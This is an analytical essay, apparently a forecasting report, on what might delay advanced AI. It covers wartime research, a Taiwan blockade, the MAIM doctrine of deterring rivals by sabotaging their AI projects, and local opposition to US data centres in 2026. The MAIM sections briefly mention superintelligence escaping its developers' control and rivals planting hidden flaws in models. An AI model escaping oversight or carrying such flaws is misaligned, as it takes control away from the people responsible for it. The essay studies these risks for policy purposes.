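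Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the wider American research effort in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). During the war, the Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities to work on radar, medicine and other military needs. Gross and Sampat used patents to trace where this money went and what happened there afterwards. Places that received more of it later produced more inventions and high-technology businesses, and the effect lasted at least into the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the fields the office had funded.

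These results are good evidence that wartime money can build up a field for decades. They are weaker evidence that the war increased invention overall, because comparing places cannot show how much the whole country would have invented in peacetime. The war certainly held back some work. Vannevar Bush, who ran the office, warned in 1945 that the war had badly reduced the training of new scientists. The government also stopped companies from making television sets for civilians between 1942 and 1945, although the technology was ready to sell.

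The United States expanded research so quickly partly because its laboratories and factories were out of the enemy's reach. In a war over Taiwan, it could waive building permits and reserve the remaining chips for AI, but it could not buy chips from factories that had stopped production. The armed forces would also want some of the remaining chips for weapons.

A government would also have less room to increase spending than the US government had in 1942. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of what the US economy produced in 1945. At their latest quarterly rate, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle alone would spend the equivalent of roughly 3 percent of US output a year on property and equipment, much of it for AI. No government could multiply this spending as quickly as the United States multiplied its nuclear research spending, which started from almost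 nothing.

Rivalry without war is more likely to speed AI up than delay it. In Bloomberg Economics' scenario of rising tension, the world loses only 0.2 percent of its output in the first year, which would hardly affect research budgets. Tension also gives governments a reason to subsidise AI and chipmakers a reason to build in safer places. TSMC announced another $100 billion investment in Arizona in July 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona*, 2026), although strong demand for chips would have justified some of it anyway.

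A blockade would probably delay AI by less than a year if it ended within months and left the chip factories intact. If the factories were destroyed, the delay could be several years. Even then, a government could speed up one project by pooling existing chips. If four developers each owned a quarter of a country's AI chips, a merged project would have four times as much compute as any one of them. A single developer whose compute tripled every year would need 15 months to achieve the same increase.

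## Deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects

A government that pooled its country's AI chips into one project would alarm its rivals, and some of them might try to disable the project before it finished. The idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) was set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that great powers would threaten such sabotage, and that the threat could stop all of them from racing. MAIM could delay the most advanced AI by years without damage to any data centre, though it could start a war if the threat failed to deter.

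### What a rival has to fear

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. If only one state had such AI, it might invent weapons faster than other countries could respond to them, and might even find a way to disable their nuclear forces. Strategists call this a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that no competitor can put up serious military resistance. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. The leading state might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, including its allies.

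A small lead could become decisive through an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. If those systems did ten years of research in one year, a rival six months behind would soon lag by five years of ordinary progress.

A government could start by spying on a rival's AI project, then escalate to covert interference with a training run, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and their power supply, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder. Starting low gives the rival several chances to back down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the threat alone might be enough, if countries police their own developers to avoid provoking an attack.

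Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this deterrence to need work to stay stable. They want governments to agree on the escalation ladder, discuss which projects they would find intolerable, and allow enough inspection for a rival to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a consumer chatbot. They also propose building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that rivals see this as a drastic escalation.

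The paper presents MAIM both as a goal and as the default state of affairs. Its authors were more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they wrote that they expected MAIM to become the default as nations recognized the possibility. The difference matters for forecasts because if states were already holding back, today's trends would include the effect, whereas a future deterrence regime would make progress slower than those trends suggest.

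The cautious version fits the evidence better. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the most advanced AI development, asked in *Refining MAIM* (2025) why nobody could yet see threats or sabotage beyond export controls. After Hendrycks and Khoja had replied to their critics, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, addressed the same question in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He finds that neither the United States nor China seems to think this way so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Chinese experts, according to most reports, see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

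### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM's name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could devastate the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They judge four of them absent from MAIM and three doubtful:

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
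|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A launch is unmistakable | Progress comes in small steps |
| Visibility | The victim sees the missiles coming | Projects can be secret, and their power is hard to judge |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | An attacker can imitate someone else |
| Surviving a first strike | Enough weapons survive to hit back | Unknown |
| Effect of the response | Devastation is very likely | Developers may move or rebuild |
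| Control | Warheads do not launch themselves | AI systems may escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know how it works | Few people know the idea |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. MAD promises retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM a state disables a project before it succeeds, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. The attacker therefore doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. The victim also doesn't need to know who was responsible, because a developer that expects anonymous sabotage still has a reason to hold back.

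That deals with attribution and with surviving a first strike, but it makes the trigger and visibility more important, because a state that acts in advance has to decide while the evidence is still incomplete, rather than waiting until the harm is obvious, as a retaliating state can. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War for this reason. In his account, peace lasted because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

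*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear half of the comparison as a formula. A first strike is worth attempting only if the value of winning is greater than:

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the loss from launching the strike itself. Suppose I = 1 and D = 100. Winning must then be worth 102 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of working, and 910 if the chance is 10%. Reliable retaliation makes attacking unattractive, so each side can safely wait.

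According to the same paper, a state cannot safely wait while a rival races to build AGI. The state that finishes first would dominate the other completely, and if it lost control of its AI, both would suffer. A threat to retaliate afterwards would not be credible. MAIM can therefore work only before the rival finishes, and it depends on whether a state can find the rival's project in time and stop it.

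### Restraint, damage and protection

Leaders hold back their AI projects for as long as they believe the threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a racing state wants to slow only its adversary, but under mutual deterrence it slows itself as well. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence would postpone the most destabilising projects for "some years", until states could move to an arrangement they can verify.

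Suppose a state carries out the threat and destroys half the chips of a developer whose compute has been growing fivefold a year. This sets the developer back about five months. If new chips keep arriving as planned, the loss soon becomes small relative to the total, and within a year the developer is less than a month behind. To cause a longer delay, the attacker also has to interrupt deliveries. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The obvious place to do that is Taiwan, but it would bring the consequences of a war there.

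Even a threat that nobody carries out makes developers spend money on guards, secrecy and spare sites. If this spending cut the compute a developer could afford by a fifth, the developer would fall less than two months behind, assuming the same fivefold growth. Moving data centres underground would probably delay a developer much longer, since the largest ones are huge and give off a great deal of heat.

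The total delay may be less than the sum of these delays, because a government that has spent heavily on protecting its AI projects has less reason to fear sabotage and may race when it would otherwise have held back. Restraint could last longest between states whose projects remain vulnerable to sabotage.

### A model of detection and sabotage

Let *d* be the chance that a rival detects a project in time, and *s* the chance that sabotage then stops it. The project finishes with a chance of 1 − *ds*:

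| Detection, *d* | Sabotage, *s* | Chance that the project finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 |

A state that relies on sabotage needs to be good at both finding rival AI projects and stopping them. For example, if it finds only half of the projects and can stop nine out of ten of those it finds, more than half still finish. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate.

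A stopped project can also start again. If every attempt faces the same odds, the average number of failures before one succeeds is *ds* ÷ (1 − *ds*), which is 0.43 in the first row and 4.3 in the last. If each failure sets the project back a year, the average delay is about five months in the first row and more than four years in the last. Moderate improvements in detection and sabotage can therefore lengthen the delay about tenfold, as long as the developer doesn't learn to avoid them.

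Whether a government would start at all depends on what it stands to gain. Let V be the value of finishing, K the cost of the project and P any further punishment that comes with the sabotage. If staying out is worth zero, racing pays on average when:

(1 − *ds*)V − *ds*P − K > 0

Suppose finishing is worth 100 times what the project costs, so V = 100 and K = 1. Without further punishment, racing is worth 69 on average in the first row of the table and 18 in the last, so the risk of losing the project would not deter anyone who values the prize that highly. For racing to be worth less than nothing on average, the further punishment, P, would have to be more than 230 in the first row, but only about 22 in the last. A state with poor intelligence and unreliable means of sabotage would therefore have to threaten a punishment about ten times as severe as a state with good intelligence and reliable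 means would.

### Detecting a project in time

Jason Ross Arnold's main objection concerns *d*. His *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips, data centres and compute, the things spies can count most easily, are unreliable signs of progress. A better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may matter just as much and is far harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors used. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

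A rival can also see a threat where there is none. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service while Washington concludes that China is close to superintelligence. Such mistakes could be common even with good intelligence, because most large AI projects are not bids for dominance. Suppose a country has 20 large projects, one of them a bid for dominance. Its rival recognises a real bid 90 percent of the time and mistakes an ordinary project for one 10 percent of the time. The rival should expect 1.9 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so about two out of three alarms would be wrong.

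Speed makes this worse, because a rival might have no time to check what it had seen if a recursion produced superintelligence within days. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections allow months to years, which would leave plenty of time to act. They also say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. This is a fair defence of their proposals, but it doesn't raise *d*, because a state with poor visibility will still miss some projects and attack others by mistake.

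The surprise over DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it first appears that a recursion could go undetected, because a recursion would need a vast number of chips to run its AI researchers, and satellites can find large data centres. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder and requires spies or inspectors. The two leading countries are not equally easy to watch. Arnold describes security at American developers as shockingly lax, while China's closed political system makes its laboratories harder to infiltrate, although Chinese companies publish many of their models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* holds that stability requires each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage, so a one-sided advantage would not be enough.

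Better intelligence on rivals also has drawbacks. A spy who can monitor a rival's project can often steal from it, which would help a lagging country catch up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) describes modelling by Armstrong and colleagues in which competitors who know too much about each other's progress neglect safety, making a catastrophe more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would still rather be able to see each other's projects than be in an all-out race that each side treats as an emergency.

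### Where to draw the line

Deterrence usually requires a *red line*, an act that will provoke a response. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, so a small mistake would leave very little time to stop recursive AI improvement that was already under way.

A government could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as *salami slicing*. OpenAI's experience supports this objection, since the share of short research tasks that its agents completed on their own doubled between March and October 2026, yet a rival would have had no obvious time to object.

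Moving the line back to the capabilities that make automated research possible is also hard because models improve at many things at once. A model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research as well. Developers, who know more about their models than a foreign government would, can't predict exactly what the next one will be able to do, and they keep finding ways to get more out of a model after training it.

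Inspections would help, and the paper suggests using the threat of sabotage to get them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state that cannot tell whether a rival has crossed the line cannot credibly threaten to attack it for doing so. The state therefore cannot use that threat to demand inspections. It would have to threaten something else, such as targets unconnected with dangerous AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably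 behave more aggressively if it knew that nothing would. A state could also use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

A government has to order the acts in these examples, and a power cut or an incursion happens at a definite moment. Companies, however, are automating research gradually, mostly to work faster, so a country could cross an ambiguous line without any of its leaders deciding to. Ambiguity would therefore be better at deterring a government from deliberately rushing to automate research than at preventing gradual automation by companies.

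MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute in data centres, which are easier to monitor and interrupt. This would also delay advanced AI for far longer, because it would stop the kind of development already going on, along with whatever benefits it would have brought.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

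Sabotage that only slows a project gives its owner little reason to abandon it. A developer that notices interference with a training run can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. MIRI says Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips of different kinds, run by different companies, would be harder to attack all at once, and an operator who saw the attack spreading could switch off the power. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of its chips, a developer whose computing power was growing fivefold a year would lose less than a month.

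MIRI's essay describes simulated crises in which teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both still made progress, but more slowly. The author had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and players' moves in a game are weak evidence about real data centres, but there is no better evidence on such attacks between great powers.

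Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could hide projects, spread them over many sites, bury them or rebuild them elsewhere. The drone attacks of 2026 provide mixed evidence. Amazon's Bahrain sites stayed out of service for months, but Yandex soon had most of its critical cloud services running elsewhere.

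Supporters of this strategy reply that advanced AI is currently unusually exposed to sabotage. Training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings, and well-resourced states can access the information of most developers. Better protection would take time and money that a developer in a hurry would rather spend on research. Delaney describes another possibility, in which China plants hidden flaws in American models or merely claims to have. The American military might then hesitate to rely on those models, even if training had finished on time.

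The two sides are partly talking about different values of *s*. It could be high today for a delay of a few months, but it is probably low for a delay of several years unless the attacker also cuts off the supply of chips. Using a single number hides this difference, which matters because a government that expected to lose only a few months might well continue its project.

Better security can also make attacks more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects, so that rivals can watch and interfere without missiles. This is awkward to ask of companies, because the same weaknesses help thieves.

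### How large the prize is

Some critics regard superintelligence as a prize so large that no threat could make racing irrational. In the model, if V is infinite, racing is worthwhile however good detection and sabotage are, as long as the project has any chance of finishing. No outcome in which everyone holds back would then be stable.

But governments rarely act as though a prize were infinite. MIRI, despite its other criticisms, notes that leaders are often averse to risk and may refuse a gamble with a high chance of failure even when it looks good on average. Finishing may also bring large losses. Suppose a government thinks it has a 30 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, an outcome it values at −200. The average value of finishing falls from 100 to 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. The punishment needed to deter the government falls from 230 to 20 in the first row of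 the table, and from 22 to about 1 in the last.

Fear of the technology could therefore restrain a government as much as fear of its rivals. In the theoretical literature, too, the outcome depends on how states value these risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* calculates the cost thresholds at which different combinations of strategies, including a moratorium on superintelligence, become states' own best choice. The jackpot objection is therefore right about a government that sees almost no danger in winning, but it is much less persuasive if the government sees great danger.

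The critics' case is stronger when a government believes that its rival will finish. Staying out of the race is worth zero only if the rival stays out too. Otherwise it could mean subjugation, and a very risky race may look better. Each side therefore has to trust its own ability to stop the other before it can safely hold back.

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raised a related objection in 2025. They argued that a state that halted its project in response to the threat would lose roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue and see whether the attack came. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that some states might continue, but argue that the threat would still help because such a state would have to pay for protection and might choose less provocative methods. If it fortified its projects and refused to negotiate, others would also know more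 about its intentions. By this argument, MAIM could delay superintelligence a little even if it deterred no one.

### The danger of escalation

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think the arrangement could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's research with growing suspicion, without knowing when the moment of danger had come. As Arnold describes it, a government that expects its rival to attack as soon as superintelligence seems close has a reason to attack first, and the rival knows this. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, could prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying the leaders' work.

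The victim could also threaten to retaliate for the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. They would then not carry out the sabotage, and American leaders who guessed this would have no reason to slow down.

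Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that escalation ladders, talks and inspections would reduce them. They are right that a great power could attack even if MAIM had never been proposed, but a public doctrine could still change how likely that is. It might make an attack on a data centre both more predictable and more acceptable, and there is no experience to show which effect would be greater.

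Other proposals aim to remove the motive for an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that wants to convince a rival that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. The rival observes a signal and then chooses whether to start a preventive conflict. The leading state can make its signal convincing by accepting a loss immediately or a penalty later if it breaks its word. Delaney sees a serious obstacle to such promises, because a state with overwhelming power could ignore the international pressure that normally enforces them. One partial remedy he mentions is training AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments.

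Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they protect and disperse those projects in case the promise fails. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one country absolute control. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar case for resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and say their strategy does not aim to restrict the pace of AI. If governments followed this advice, most of the delay from MAIM would disappear, leaving only the cost of protection.

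### The chance of a real delay

Delaney, although he co-wrote the article that doubted MAIM would work, later put numbers on it. For simplicity he assumed that the United States leads and China threatens. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he saw a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI development effectively enough to delay it by at least six months, and then another 60 percent chance that the United States would back down and not risk a world war:

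0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

Delaney therefore estimates about a one-in-four chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, and possibly by much more. If each of his probabilities were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 39 percent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 percent. He acknowledges that the steps also influence one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. Even if the United States decided to continue and nobody backed down, the attack itself could delay development by six months.

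A one-in-four chance of a long delay seems reasonable, though perhaps slightly high while neither government appears to see the contest in these terms. Shorter delays are more likely, because covert sabotage is an old practice and needs no doctrine. Outsiders might never learn of these shorter delays, and a developer whose training run failed for no clear reason could suspect a fault in its own software.

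The threat could also bring superintelligence sooner. Mazarr and his colleagues note that a state that built superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to prevent the attack, so a red line set close to that point may encourage states to rush the last stage of development. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argued that stealing a rival's model counts as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. But the theft would also let the thief reach the same level of AI sooner than it could have on its own.

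## Public opposition to data centres

American residents slowed AI projects in 2026 by legal means. A data centre needs approval from several authorities, and voters can put pressure on most of them. Opponents blocked or delayed well over $100 billion of projects in the first half of the year and made data centres a major issue in November's midterm elections, which chose a new Congress and many state governors. Opponents have probably reduced the supply of compute by much less than these projects would have added, because projects with permits can usually continue and developers can move some of the others.

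### Where opponents can stop a project

A developer first needs a site where the town or county allows data centres. If the land is reserved for farms or houses, local officials have to rezone it, and residents can lobby against the change, challenge it or campaign for a public vote. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes ten Ohio cities and villages that amended their charters to restrict large data centres. A charter is a town's basic law, so a developer cannot get round these restrictions just by persuading the next council.

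Regulators also issue permits for air pollution and, at some sites, for drawing or discharging water. Air permits have become more important because many developers now generate their own electricity. New Jersey requires companies to get a permit before installing any generator of 37 kilowatts or more, and a certificate to operate it, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center fined more than $1 million*.

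Utilities and grid operators can refuse or postpone a data centre's connection to the grid. State commissions usually regulate electricity rates, and voters in some states elect the commissioners. In Georgia, where data centres' effect on bills had become a campaign issue, Democrats won two of the commission's five seats in 2025. They took a third in November 2026 and now control the commission for the first time since 1996.

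Neighbours can sue over noise or pollution, but a lawsuit does not necessarily stop a data centre from running. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 69 unpermitted generators to power its Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis. When opponents sued, the US Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the case. Tom's Hardware's *New Jersey hits Microsoft-linked AI data center with record fine* reports that the company eventually agreed to remove the generators over more than a year as new power plants replace them.

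### Why people object

Electricity bills are among the most common complaints. A utility that builds power lines and power stations for a data centre may spread the cost over all its customers. A data centre that paid more than the cost of serving it would lower other customers' bills, so the effect depends on the rates regulators set. Residents also object to water use, constant noise, air pollution and the loss of farmland. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour.

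Many opponents think their towns gain little from data centres. The centres need few permanent staff, and Texas's tax breaks for them could cost $9 billion over six years, according to an official estimate in Mint. Developers also ask local officials to sign secrecy agreements, so residents may hear about a project late. In *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026), Ohio congressman Greg Landsman said people in his district also worry about losing their jobs to AI.

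Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans disapproved of data centres in their communities, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). In a CBS exit poll in November, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre. Little of this opposition comes from people who accept data centres in general but don't want one near their homes. An ABC News poll found 72 percent against data centres in their own community and 66 percent against building more anywhere in the country, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) in American Journal News, a partisan outlet.

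Supporters of data centres point to construction jobs, investment in infrastructure and tax revenue. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need and to introduce new environmental protection plans. If regulators enforced such promises, much of the complaint about bills would go away, but the complaints about noise and land would remain.

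### How many projects have run into trouble

In October the Financial Times reported that developers had delayed, withdrawn or failed to get approval for at least 47 large American data centre projects in 2026. iNews24's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (2026), which relays the count, attributes these setbacks to power shortages, slow permits and financing costs. Local opposition therefore probably explains only some of them.

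Data Center Watch, a research project that counts only cases of local opposition, found 75 blocked or delayed projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter. These totals include both cancellations and delays, and developers would have spent the money over several years.

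Hundreds of municipalities have banned data centres. In New Jersey alone, an environmental group had listed more than 70 local bans and pauses by September and thought the true number was probably over 100, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ high-density data center hit with $1 million fine*.

### The pause in Texas

A state-wide pause matters most in Texas, which was on course to overtake Virginia as the world's largest data-centre market. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had courted the industry, told state regulators and ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, to stop approving connections until they had audited the projects. Developers would have to report who owned them, how much water they would use, how they would cool their chips and what tax breaks they received. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) reports that up to 474 gigawatts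 of projects were waiting to connect, more than five times the grid's record demand. Officials thought developers would most likely build about 65 gigawatts of this by 2032.

Abbott set no end date for the pause, which at first covered only grid connections. In September he extended it to environmental permits, but critics said most mid-size projects were still exempt and the state had no clear way to enforce it. The audit was due to end in December.

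Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott, takes office on 19 January. She plans to halt all new approvals until the legislature passes rules on electricity, water, tax breaks and residents' say in decisions, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). She can probably extend the pause on her own authority, but new laws must pass the state Senate, which Republicans still control. A majority of senators have already signed a bill on cooling, water, the grid and tax breaks. The bill's rules would apply from September 2027, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

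Hinojosa has said that existing permits will remain valid. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites figures from Modo Energy, a research firm, showing that developers have about 25 gigawatts under construction in Texas and permits for another 4.6. Another 90 gigawatts have only been announced or are still at the grid-study stage. If the freeze lasted from August 2026 until the legislature finishes in May 2027, it would therefore hardly affect computing capacity in 2027. It would mainly delay sites due to open around 2029, because large sites take so long to build. The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms* reports that analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, expected Hinojosa's victory to raise developers' costs more than it restricted construction.

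### The November elections

On 3 November US voters approved 44 local measures to restrict data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other counts differ slightly, but all show the industry losing almost everywhere. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

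These votes are good evidence of opinion in the places that held them. Many of these places already had organised opposition, since more than half of the measures were citizens' initiatives. The industry also had plenty of opportunity to make its case. According to a group that opposes data centres, technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

It is harder to tell how much data centres influenced the races for Congress and governor. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites an analysis in which the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose.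 But many of them were presumably Republicans, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Abbott lost even though his message on data centres had become almost the same as Hinojosa's.

### What Congress and the states have proposed since

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on building AI data centres that would last until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Some House Democrats renewed the call on 17 November, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, also wants a moratorium.

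It has little chance of becoming law while Donald Trump, who strongly supports data centres, is president. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in both chambers. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Proposals about who pays for electricity have wider support. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and direct the national energy regulator to protect households from data centres' power costs. Landsman wants to require data centres that draw more than 50 megawatts at peak to pay for the power and infrastructure they need.

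New taxes could slow construction more. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Ruben Gallego to tax data centres' gross revenue at 10 percent. The $10 billion data centre in the earlier example needed revenue of $2.8 billion a year to clear its debt at 7 percent interest. The tax would cut the share of revenue its owner keeps after running costs from 50 to 40 percent. The data centre would then need $3.6 billion a year, a larger increase than if the interest rate rose from 7 to 11 percent.

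States can restrict data centres without Trump's consent, and they control more of the necessary approvals than the federal government does. New York lawmakers are considering a state-wide ban, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses. The Trump administration wants to open federal land to data centres, partly to bypass state and local opposition. At least a dozen Democrats in Congress have proposed or endorsed bills to prevent this.

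### Vineland: from missing permits to late compute

In Vineland, New Jersey, DataOne is building a 300-megawatt data centre for the neocloud Nebius, which will use it to supply Microsoft under a contract worth up to $19.4 billion. DataOne first planned to power the site with 32 gas engines. It later chose fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center accused of operating natural gas generators without permit*. While it waited for the fuel cells, it used temporary gas generators.

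State inspectors found these 62 generators on 29 July. Each was more than 50 times the size at which New Jersey requires a permit, and DataOne had not applied for one. In August DataOne also received stop-work notices because it had begun preparing for a fuel tank and fuel cells without the city's approval.

On 22 September the state fined DataOne $1.07 million and gave it 45 days to get permits or stop using the generators. DataOne disagreed with the decision but said it would apply for the permits. The fine was tiny compared with the Microsoft contract. The deadline mattered more, because the generators could together supply about 123 megawatts.

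That deadline fell on 6 November. Six days later, Nebius said it would deliver just over half of the contracted capacity by the end of 2026 and the rest in the second quarter of 2027. It explained that DataOne had stopped using temporary power earlier than expected while switching to fuel cells, according to Jolyen (2026), in *Nebius Plans $45 Billion AI Infrastructure Spending Despite Microsoft Project Delays*. The fine, the deadline and the new delivery dates are documented, but the early shutdown is Nebius's own account. The dates make it likely that the state's order caused the shutdown, but this is an inference. Residents had complained about the site for months and two neighbours had sued over noise, but there is no clear sign that the lawsuit delayed the work.

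The connection to Microsoft's spending is weaker. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that delays at neoclouds had kept spending below expectations, and the company cut its capital expenditure forecast for the year by $5 billion, about ten days of such spending at its latest quarterly rate. Microsoft did not say which neoclouds were late. Aterio, a research firm, inferred that the problems might involve Vineland and a Texas project run by another neocloud, IREN. It estimated that about 140 megawatts at Vineland could slip into 2027, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). IREN had blamed an earlier delay on an equipment shortage, so even if Aterio is right, permits may explain only part of the cut.

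### Less compute, or compute somewhere else

A developer that one town turns away may build in another. Training is especially easy to move because a training cluster does not have to be near its users. If chips are scarcer than buildings, blocking a site hardly reduces total compute, since the chips will be used elsewhere. Brandt Vermillion of Modo Energy thinks that if Hinojosa exempts projects with permits, developers in Texas should worry more about the supply of chips than about her pause.

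For now, suitable sites seem scarce. Microsoft evidently could not redirect all of its unspent $5 billion to other data centres in time. ServerNews reports that 30 to 50 percent of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 could slip to 2027 or later because of power shortages and other problems. Public opposition makes this worse by leaving fewer alternative sites. About half of the proposed additions in the United States could face stricter local scrutiny after the elections, according to *Democratic victories put billions in AI data center projects at risk*.

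Developers can also build abroad, but residents there object too. Opposition has disrupted about $42 billion of investment in Europe and $77 billion in the United States, according to estimates by the research firm STL Partners in The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*. The American figure is far below Data Center Watch's totals, so all these estimates are rough. Scotland has frozen planning permission for new hyperscale sites, and a new Danish law could give data centres the lowest priority for electricity. The Gulf states are still building data centres, but the sites are within range of Iranian drones.

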